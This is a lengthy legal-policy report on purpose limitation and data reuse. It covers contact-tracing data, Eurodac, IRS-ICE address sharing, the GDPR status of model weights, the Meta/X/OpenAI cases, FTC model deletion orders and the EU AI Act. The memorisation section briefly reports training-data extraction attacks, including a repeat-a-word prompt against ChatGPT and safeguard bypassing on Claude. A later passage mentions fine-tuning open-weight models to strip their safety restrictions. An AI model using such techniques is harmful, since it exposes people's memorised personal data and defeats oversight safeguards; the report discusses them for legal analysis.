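Public authorities in Mainz, Germany, broke the law when they reused Covid-19 contact-tracing data to look for witnesses. The Luca app let restaurant guests check in by scanning a code, so that health offices could warn them if another guest had Covid-19. In late November 2021 a man fell after leaving a restaurant in the city, and later died. The local health office used Luca to obtain the guests' details for the police, who contacted 21 people as possible witnesses. The regional broadcaster SWR reported the story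 in January 2022.

Germany's Infection Protection Act expressly forbade using guest data for anything except contact tracing. The Luca app also prevented anyone from decrypting a guest list unless both the health office and the restaurant released it. According to the app's operator, the health office simulated an infection and the restaurant then agreed to the release. Requiring both parties to approve gives little protection if one can mislead the other about the purpose.

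The public prosecutor's office apologised, accepted that it had lacked a legal basis, and said it would not use the data again. The state's data-protection commissioner opened an inquiry. A fine was never likely, because German law generally exempts public authorities from data-protection fines, although the Netherlands allows its regulator to fine them.

Singapore's police broke a government promise about contact-tracing data without breaking the law. The government launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020, and a minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, in answer to a question in Parliament, another minister said that police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them obtain almost any evidence for an investigation. They had already done so once, in a murder case. Balakrishnan said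 he had not had the Code in mind when he gave his assurance. Singapore's data-protection law doesn't apply to public agencies, so its regulator had no breach to punish.

After a public outcry, Parliament passed a new law within a month. It restricted the data to contact tracing and to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape, and made other uses an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The law therefore authorised the use that had angered people, but removed the police's much wider power to obtain the data for any offence. People who had installed the app because of the minister's original assurance got less protection than he had described, but more than the law had previously given them.

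### When a legislature changes the purpose

A regulator can punish a controller for breaking the rule, but not a parliament for changing what the rule permits. The GDPR leaves room for such laws, and only a court with the power to review legislation can overturn one, as Germany's constitutional court did in its 1983 census ruling.

The EU has used legislation to widen the purpose of its asylum database, Eurodac. The database began operating in January 2003 to help determine which country had to examine an asylum claim. It held the fingerprints of asylum seekers aged 14 and over and of people caught crossing the border irregularly. A 2013 regulation allowed police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, to search it from July 2015 when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Police had to search other databases first and show reasonable grounds for thinking that Eurodac would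 help.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises on such laws, objected in 2012 that nobody had shown the need for police access. He warned against using data for a new purpose merely because the authorities already had it, especially when the people were so vulnerable. Lawmakers approved the access anyway. Another regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable from June 2026, adds facial images, lowers the minimum age to six, and makes controlling irregular migration an explicit purpose.

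Lawmakers published the proposals, debated them and voted, and no official misused the database. Koops's definition of function creep depends on the absence of debate, so these changes may not count. An asylum seeker might reasonably find that little comfort, since she has no vote in the EU and cannot claim asylum without giving her fingerprints. The safeguards in such a case are the quality of the debate and any court ruling on the resulting law.

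### Addresses from American tax records

Sometimes the dispute is over whether the legislature has authorised the new use. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects addresses to administer taxes, including from immigrants who have no legal status but must still file returns. Congress made tax records confidential in 1976, after President Nixon had sought to use them against his opponents. One exception lets agencies obtain certain information, such as an address, for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must provide the person's name and address and give its reasons for the request.

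In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use this exception for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied around 47,000. The agreement had become public through a lawsuit by immigrants' organisations.

The courts have disagreed about it, partly because they faced different questions.

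- In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement, since on paper it only repeated what the statute allowed. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld her decision on 24 February 2026.
- In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in a separate case, suspended the sharing because the way the IRS had actually carried it out was probably unlawful.
- On 5 February 2026 Judge Indira Talwani, in Massachusetts, barred ICE from using the addresses it had received.
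- On 26 February Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times, by releasing addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper one of its own.

Whether a reuse is lawful under this exception thus depends on whether ICE filled in the request properly. Because the request must include an address, an agency can ask the IRS to confirm or update what it knows about a suspect, but can't use the tax system to find people it has lost track of. In February 2026, an IRS official told the court that the IRS had disclosed addresses in response to incomplete requests. By then ICE had held the data for six months. A court can forbid officers to use an address, but it is much harder to check that nobody has already acted on it.

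### Is the rule unenforceable?

Clearview defied European regulators but obeyed an American settlement. In May 2022, to end a case the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data, it agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Illinois courts could have punished it for refusing. Clearview is still the best evidence for the view that purpose limitation can't be enforced, and that evidence is strong on deletion. But its defiance of Europe is better evidence of the limited reach of European regulators than of a company's inability to comply with limits on use.

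Regulators have also had some success against Clearview's customers. In February 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used the service without authorisation. Clearview said in 2024 that it had no customers in the EU. If that is right, the European bans have kept the tool from most European police forces, though Europeans' faces are still in the database.

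The rule works best against a controller that is nearby and easy to identify. In May 2019, Belgium's regulator imposed its first GDPR fine, €2,000 for a plain breach of purpose limitation, on a mayor who had sent election messages to email addresses he had received from residents in correspondence about a property. Hungary's regulator could likewise fine Digi because the company had its business and customers in Hungary.

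Detection is a more general weakness, since none of these cases began with a regulator's own inspection. Twitter disclosed its own reuse, a hacker told Digi about its forgotten database, journalists exposed Clearview and the Mainz police, and a question from a member of parliament brought the Singapore case to light. The Belgian residents could complain only because they received the mayor's messages. Reuse that the people concerned cannot see is therefore probably under-represented in the record, though nobody can say by how much. The record also omits companies that dropped plans on legal advice, which would make the rule look weaker than it is.

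## When data protection law reaches a trained model

A regulator that finds an unlawful reuse of personal data can order the controller to delete the data, but a controller that has already trained a model on it may keep most of the benefit. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it covers the model itself only if the weights count as personal data. If they do, storing, selling or running the model is processing, and every holder needs a specified purpose and a legal basis for it. Otherwise, the GDPR doesn't apply to these activities until someone puts personal data into the model.

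Data protection law restricts trade in personal data, which gives companies a reason to trade in models trained on that data instead. Veale, Binns and Edwards observed in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that firms were already renting out and selling such models, partly for this reason.

### Are weights personal data?

The argument that a model can itself be personal data comes largely from the same paper. Veale and colleagues pointed to two kinds of attack that can sometimes get from a trained model back to the people in its training data, which lawyers had tended to assume was impossible. In model inversion, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the model to infer others. Researchers had done this with a model that recommends doses of an anticoagulant, using demographic details to help recover patients' genetic markers. Membership inference reveals only whether a person's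 record was in the training set, but that is sensitive information if, for example, everyone in the set had dementia.

The legal argument rests on a comparison with pseudonymised data. The vulnerable model is like a set of coded records, and the attacker's other information is like the key. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that data can be personal even if someone else holds the key.

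Veale and colleagues had doubts about applying the law this way. They knew of no such attack outside research. They worried that if one person's objection could stop anyone from consulting the model, each of the millions of people in the training data would have a veto. They also thought it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, since a model that profiles people harmfully but leaks nothing would not be covered.

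Hamburg's data-protection commissioner took the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024. He argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, but no personal data. He concluded that people can exercise their rights over the model's inputs and outputs but not over its weights, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

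Research on memorisation gives some support to each side. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names and phone numbers that appeared in only one document. Two years later Milad Nasr, Carlini and others made ChatGPT depart from its normal behaviour by asking it to repeat a single word forever, and recovered more than 10,000 training passages for about $200. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, almost verbatim, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

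But a famous novel appears many times in training data, while a complaint about a router probably appears once. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model of that size, on more than 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. So the model can have memorised only a tiny part of its training data, but nobody can easily tell whose details are in that part.

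In November 2025 two courts disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not a copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce on request. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither court interpreted the GDPR.

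### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB settled on a position between Hamburg's and the broadest reading of the 2018 argument. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a regulator must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

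1. that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The regulator has to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, given the cost, the time and the available technology. "Anyone else" includes people who were never supposed to have the model, so a model that only employees can reach needs less testing than one that anyone can download. Redeployment can therefore change a model's legal status even if the weights stay the same, because a company that publishes an internal model exposes it to many more possible attackers.

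Some models fail the test by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For the rest, the controller has to produce evidence, which may include records of how it removed personal data before training and results of tests against known attacks. The controller may also have used differential privacy, which adds measured noise during training so that no single person's record makes a noticeable difference to the model. A controller whose documents do not support its claim may be in breach of the GDPR even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

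The test is hard for a large general-purpose model to pass, because memorising one person's phone number could be enough to fail it. A model that passes may also fail later, because testers can show resistance only to the attacks they tried.

A September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice could help companies that receive models from others. The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A company that downloads a model might argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands for the same reason. That argument is weak wherever methods for extracting personal data from the weights are public and cheap.

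### Deploying a model that was trained unlawfully

The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model after unlawful training, and the EDPB answered with three scenarios. Suppose the broadband provider described earlier trained its general-purpose model on old customer chats without a legal basis.

In the first scenario, the weights still contain personal data and the provider runs the model itself. The regulator decides whether training and running the model are separate purposes, and how far the original unlawful processing affects the later use. If the provider relies on legitimate interests, that unlawful processing counts against it in the balancing test, partly because customers would not have expected this use. If the regulator orders the provider to delete the unlawfully processed data, the provider can no longer process that data by running the model.

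In the second scenario, the provider sells the model to a buyer such as a bank. The bank becomes a controller of any personal data the weights contain, and it has to check that the model was not developed by processing data unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and it should check more thoroughly if its own use is riskier. A bank that overlooked a published decision against the provider would struggle to show that it had checked properly. If nobody has yet discovered the breach, though, the bank can do little more than read the provider's documents.

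The third scenario is the most favourable to the provider. If the provider makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The regulator can still penalise the training and must verify the claim of anonymity. But a company could profit from unlawful training if the model is worth more than the fine.

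Purpose limitation plays only a small part in the EDPB's analysis. The EDPB used "unlawful" to mean training that lacked a legal basis, and it expressly left the compatibility test to national regulators. It wanted developers to give some detail about purpose even at an early stage, including the type of model, its expected functions, and whether they plan to sell it. For a general-purpose model, those details would still leave the later uses open.

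### Meta, X and OpenAI

The most detailed judgment on AI training as a reuse of data concerns Meta. In April 2025 the company announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing a conversational assistant. The proposed Digital Omnibus would expressly confirm legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. The judges also gave weight to three safeguards: the posts were already public, Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and users could object before training began (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

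The judges thought users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. They also saw a clear difference between improving an existing service and building a separate model for everyone. These findings would weigh against compatibility under the five-factor test. But the consumer association had not focused on purpose limitation, so the court dealt mainly with legal basis, where it found that the right to object made up for users' lack of expectation about older posts.

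The court also declined to weigh what people might later do with the model when it approved the reuse of the data. It considered harms such as disinformation or manipulation too hard to foresee at the training stage, and said that people could take action against them separately. That is a reasonable way to decide an urgent case about training.

The Cologne judgment is final, though heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring full proceedings. The association's lawyer told Computer Weekly that it was considering doing so. Meta fared slightly worse in another German case, where court documents indicated that the training probably did break EU privacy law but that the Dutch foundation SOMI had applied too late for an injunction (Tar, *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, 2025). SOMI has since started a collective action for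 damages in Germany, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). That action appears to be still pending.

X has faced Ireland's Data Protection Commission three times over AI training. In 2024, after the commission took it to court, X promised to permanently stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and the commission closed its investigation, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again*. In April 2025, the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used such posts to train the Grok models. It can fine the company up to 4% of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data to* (2025). The commission does not seem to have published a decision as of early December 2026.

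The third dispute involves Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X had trained models on information about other people that the agent gathered while working for its users. People who wrote to a Grok Bot user never chose the service and may not know it exists. Ireland's Data Protection Commission called the practice a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had paused it, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, discloses recent talks with several global technology companies about agents and related model training.

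In December 2024, Italy's data protection regulator announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also ordered a public awareness campaign. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

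PPC Land explains that in the court's full reasoning, published in May, the judge found that Italy had no jurisdiction over the case, and did not find OpenAI innocent. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Italian investigation began, but it opened one in Ireland before the fine. The only further appeal is to Italy's Court of Cassation, on points of law. Whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully therefore remains undecided, more than three years after Italy first intervened.

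### Orders to destroy a model

None of these European cases has so far forced a company to destroy a model. In the United States, the FTC has obtained several orders that require companies to do so. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it made from the data as well as the data itself. This report uses the term "model deletion order".

The first was against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz that also collected data about tens of millions of their friends. Cambridge Analytica used the data to predict people's personalities and aim political advertising at them. In December 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and everything derived from it, including algorithms and equations. By then the company was insolvent and had not contested the case, so the order mattered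 mostly as a precedent.

Everalbum is a clearer case of function creep. Its app, Ever, stored people's photographs. Between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of faces from them and used these, together with public datasets, to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. Under a settlement that the FTC finalised in May 2021, it had to delete three things:

- the photographs and videos of users who had closed their accounts;
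- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent;
- every face-recognition model or algorithm it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The company had collected the children's data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models or algorithms built with it.

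The FTC has since used the remedy against other kinds of business. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, also required the company to tell third parties to delete images and algorithms. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historic data and the products developed from that data, with some exceptions.

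Checking compliance is the weak point. Everalbum and WW each had 90 days to destroy their models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Neither order required an outside expert to inspect the servers. The threat of prosecution will deter most executives from lying, but an employee can copy a model file in minutes. Cambridge Analytica assured Facebook that it had deleted the quiz data, but in March 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed.

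European regulators have a similar power. According to the EDPB, if a controller cannot erase only the unlawfully used part of a training dataset, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data involved, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

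These considerations favour the owners of expensive models. Everalbum could absorb the loss of its model, since it said it had already released a new face-recognition model that used none of Ever's photographs. A developer that has spent billions on a general-purpose model would argue that the unlawful data was a tiny share of the total, and that deletion would also punish customers who depend on the model. It could pay lawyers to argue this for years. But a developer with more to lose also has more reason to check its data before training, if it believes a regulator would order deletion. The FTC's record does not yet show that it would, because none of the models it has ordered destroyed was on a similar scale.

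With an open-weight model, the order comes too late to reach the copies people have already downloaded. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. A regulator could make Meta delete its own copies and stop distributing them, and the GDPR could require Meta to notify those who received the data, unless that proved impossible or took disproportionate effort. But the order would not bind the people who hold the other copies. In Europe, each of them might be a controller if the weights contain personal data, and the regulator would have to find them and proceed against them separately. Models fine-tuned from those copies, or trained on their outputs, would be even harder to trace.

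### Uses that the rule does not reach

If Kintsugi's depression model contains no personal data, purpose limitation would not apply when an employer in the EU downloads it, even if the employer intends to screen job applicants with it. The rule applies once the employer runs an applicant's recorded interview through the model. The recording is personal data and the resulting score is probably health data, so the employer needs a specified purpose, a legal basis and an exception to the ban on processing health data. These requirements protect the applicant, but the 35,000 people whose voices trained the model have no say in how the employer uses it.

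The GDPR can also apply to a model's outputs. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. That inquiry does not depend on whether Grok's weights are personal data.

Many powerful uses involve no personal data, however. A model trained to answer customers' questions may also be able to find flaws in the software that runs a power station. If the weights are anonymous and no personal data goes in or comes out, the holder can change the model's purpose without breaching purpose limitation, which is why some legal scholars want to attach a purpose to the model itself. The GDPR also doesn't cover national security, even when a government feeds people's data into a model.

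## Rules that tie a purpose to the model itself

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose to close the gap that the GDPR leaves around anonymous models. They would give each model its own purpose, which would bind every later holder whether or not the weights contain personal data. They circulated the paper in January 2024 and published it in a law journal in 2025. The EU has not adopted their proposal. Its AI Act, which began to apply in stages in February 2025, also uses a system's purpose, but it usually lets a company choose a new one and attaches duties to that choice.

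### One rule for models and one for datasets

The proposal consists of two definitions.

- Purpose limitation for models means that nobody may train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which its training data was collected.
- Purpose limitation for training datasets means that anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was first collected, and must keep both the training and the use of the model to those purposes.

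The dataset rule deals with anonymised records, which the GDPR doesn't cover. A company could still receive and store such records, but once it began training on them it would have to trace them to their source. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this "backward accountability". It puts the burden on the latest holder, who can refuse to buy data of unknown origin, whereas the people it describes can't follow it through several sales.

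The scholars have not settled how close a new purpose must be to the old one. Their definition for models allows only the original purposes, but they mention compatible ones elsewhere and leave the choice to later research. On the strict reading, Kintsugi could not have turned its mental health technology into a detector of fake voices. If compatible purposes are enough, someone has to define "compatible", and the scholars reject the GDPR's five factors as much too vague.

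### A hospital's model in the hands of an insurer

Their main example is close to Kintsugi's case, although they wrote it two years before Kintsugi released its model. A research group at a public university hospital asks psychiatric patients to volunteer voice recordings and anonymised medical records. The patients agree because they want better diagnosis and treatment. The group trains a model to predict depression and anxiety disorders from speech, leaving no personal data in the weights, and sells a copy to an insurance company. The insurer runs it on the voices of people who phone to apply for a policy.

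As with Kintsugi's model, the GDPR applies only once the insurer analyses a caller's voice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to consent or go without insurance. The insurer can also build the model into a larger one that outputs only a risk score, so that no diagnosis appears. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a program that incorporates a model for predicting hepatitis B can decide whom to invite to an interview without storing or displaying a prediction about hepatitis. A rejected applicant would find it almost impossible to prove that the model had influenced the decision.

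The rule for models would prohibit selling the model to an insurer to price insurance, because that is neither clinical research nor treatment. If the insurer instead bought the anonymised recordings and trained its own model, the rule for datasets would prohibit that.

Most of the people this protects were never in the study. A model trained on a few thousand patients can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice the insurer can record, so the patients' decision to volunteer affects strangers. The scholars conclude that possessing such a model is itself a form of power over other people, and that the law should control possession before anyone uses the model. I find this convincing for a model that does one sensitive thing, but less so for a model that can do many things, one of which is estimating a stranger's illness.

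### Registration and supervision

Anyone who trains or reuses a model would have to go through up to four steps:

1. trace the training data and check that its original purpose fits the model's;
2. assess in advance what else people could use the model for, including uses the developer does not intend;
3. register the model in a public database if any of those other uses is high-risk;
4. for a registered model, wait for the supervisory authority's decision before publishing the weights.

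Registration would cover models that could serve a use on the AI Act's high-risk list, models that could affect large numbers of people (for example, through office software), and powerful open-weight models. At the last step, the authority could allow publication or require what the scholars call hosted access, under which the developer keeps the weights and is responsible for who uses the model and for what. They suggest that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing parts of the AI Act, supervise the scheme. They specify no penalties and do not say what would happen to a model after a breach.

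Kintsugi would have had to register, since an employer or insurer could misuse its model. The authority might well have refused to let it publish the weights. That would have left only hosted access, which Kintsugi couldn't have provided because it was closing. Unless a university or public body had taken over the model, the rule would have meant shelving seven years' work.

### Can a general-purpose model have a purpose?

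A large language model learns from trillions of words that people wrote for many different purposes, such as selling bicycles, complaining about landlords or explaining calculus. No developer could trace all those purposes, and no single use of the model would fit them all. Taken literally, the rule for datasets would therefore prohibit training most large language models.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept much of this. They argue that general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, roughly the largest and most widely used, should also have to keep to stated purposes, and they acknowledge that this rules out models without a fixed purpose. A democratic process would draw up a list of permitted purposes, users and settings for these models. Their position is consistent, but it turns a proposal for closing a loophole in data protection into a system for licensing the uses of AI. Someone would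 have to decide whether a chatbot may help with tax returns, children's stories or contract law, and make another decision each time users found a new use.

A developer of a narrower model could evade the rule by stating its purpose broadly. The scholars' own example of a purpose is "medical care", which would satisfy few of the regulators who found "future research" too vague. An insurer could argue that its wellness programme is a kind of medical care. The scholars recognise that developers can describe the same purpose more or less broadly, so they don't want developers to decide alone. They point to the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records that was still a proposal when they wrote. It lists the purposes for which organisations may reuse the records, including public health monitoring and testing medical algorithms, and prohibits others, including decisions to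 exclude people from insurance. Such lists would prevent the insurer from passing off its wellness programme as medical care. They would also make the original purpose less important, because the list, rather than the patients' consent, would determine how the hospital's model may be used.

### Research, useful reuse and copies

Before anyone proposed purpose limitation for models, several legal scholars had argued that the rule for personal data is a poor fit for data-driven research. In 2013, Mireille Hildebrandt set out the argument that the value of analysing large datasets lies in finding patterns nobody expected, so it makes little sense to require a stated purpose beforehand. Tal Zarsky called the GDPR incompatible with big data, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova looked for ways the regulation could accommodate such analysis.

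Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule leaves researchers free to explore, because basic research would be a valid purpose. Taking the resulting model out of research and applying it to people would require a new review. This largely answers Hildebrandt's point, since by then the researchers know what they have found. The reply works less well with the strict definition, under which a model trained on research data could never leave research.

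In 2021, Isabel Hahn argued for enforcing purpose limitation more strictly against companies with great power over data. She proposed judging a new use by the norms of the setting in which people had shared their information, an approach the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. The scholars answer that an anonymous model has no data subject whose expectations it could violate. Their reply is odd because they argue elsewhere that patients' reasonable expectations should extend to any model trained on their data. I think Hahn's approach supports the scholars' case.

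A further objection is that reuse often does good. A rule that limited Whisper to transcribing speech, for example, would have prevented Kintsugi from building its depression model on it. The scholars argue that limits can help research in the long run, because patients who fear that their recordings will end up with an insurer may stop volunteering. They cite newspaper reports from 2023 that UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers' health data, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies. They also argue that the social benefits of AI were still speculative in most fields, while the harms were proven. That claim was too sweeping even in 2024, when people with hearing loss already relied on automatic captions. The argument about trust is stronger, but it applies mainly to models trained on data that people volunteered or had to hand over, whereas Whisper was trained on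 recordings from the internet.

The proposal would be harder to enforce against copies of a model. The stated purpose would bind anyone who uses, modifies or republishes an open-weight model, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier concede that such models are difficult to control or retract once they have spread, so they want the authority to decide before publication. Their rule would give a regulator legal grounds to act against an employer that misuses a downloaded copy, but it wouldn't help the regulator find that employer. It would also do little about weights that developers outside the EU publish, or about those already in circulation.

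### What the AI Act means by a purpose

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, modelled largely on product safety law. It puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and fewer on deployers, such as an employer that uses the system. The Act distinguishes a system, such as a chatbot, from the model inside it. The language model that produces a chatbot's answers can also run inside a translation tool or a toy.

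How strictly the Act treats a system depends mostly on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended purpose. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and many police and border tasks. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product.

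The provider thus largely determines its own duties by how it describes its product. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that it can state a harmless purpose, and they would let a supervisory authority decide instead. A provider can also exempt a system whose use is on the list by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment and register the system, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which should rule out most tools for ranking job applicants.

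### When someone else changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company that gives a new purpose to a system it got from someone else becomes the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties, if the new purpose makes the system high-risk. The company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. Moving a system from one use that is not high-risk to another does not make the company its provider.

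The advantage of this rule is that whoever makes a system high-risk is responsible for it, however many owners it has had. But the rule can also produce strange results. If a personnel manager pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten, then on a literal reading her employer has become the provider of a high-risk AI system and should have assessed its conformity with the Act beforehand. Few employers would realise this, and a regulator would have no obvious way of finding out.

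The original provider must give the new one the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives providers a reason to prohibit high-risk uses in their terms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already doing so in their use policies to reduce their exposure to the Act. An employer who ignores the prohibition still has the new provider's duties, but has to meet them without the original provider's help. The 2026 amendments introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duty to cooperate, which gives providers another reason to prohibit high-risk uses.

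The Act has a separate test for someone who modifies a general-purpose model rather than a system. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said that the modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. To reach that threshold with Llama 3.1 8B, someone would have to train the whole model on roughly 5 trillion more word fragments. A recruitment company that fine-tuned it on 100,000 interview transcripts of 5,000 words each would use fewer than a billion.

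The threshold measures effort, which is a poor guide to whether the purpose has changed. Fine-tuning on far less text can turn a general assistant into a specialised screening tool. The recruitment company would still become the provider of a high-risk system because of the tool's purpose. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safety restrictions, and then republishes the weights without building a system around them, would usually fall below the threshold.

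### Purposes that the Act forbids

For a short list of uses, Article 5 does what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want and forbids the purpose. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things:

- certain forms of social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, as Clearview did;
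- inferring people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

An employer in the EU that ran Kintsugi's model on applicants' voices would probably break the Act's ban on emotion recognition, whatever the model's licence allows. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban to recruitment as well, and treat a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as prohibited despite the medical exception. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and an employer could argue that depression is an illness and not an emotion.

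The European Union's 2026 amendments added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans show how lawmakers can forbid a purpose without forbidding a general-purpose tool. A provider breaks them if it intends its system to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. This applies even if the system was lawful or the deployer had to get round its safeguards.

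The amendment names one use and requires each party to do what it can to prevent it. The provider doesn't have to name every permitted use or trace its training data. Under the recitals, how the provider distributed an open-weight system is one factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable after someone circumvents the safeguards.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up their authorities.

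| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

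Article 25 is in the part of the Act that was postponed, so until December 2027 a company can turn a chatbot into a recruitment tool without taking on a provider's high-risk duties. For changes of purpose, the delay is therefore close to a pause. The National Law Review warned organisations against treating the amendments as a general pause, which is fair for the prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models.

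Its effects can also outlast 2027. A high-risk system that is on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the company can keep selling units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. But many such tools run on hosted models that their developers replace every few months, and a regulator could treat the replacement as a significant change, though the amendments don't settle whether it is one.

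### From chatbot to recruitment to targeting

Suppose a developer trains a large general-purpose model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks and any use policy, but the Act doesn't specify what that policy should forbid. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot because they come from the same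 company.

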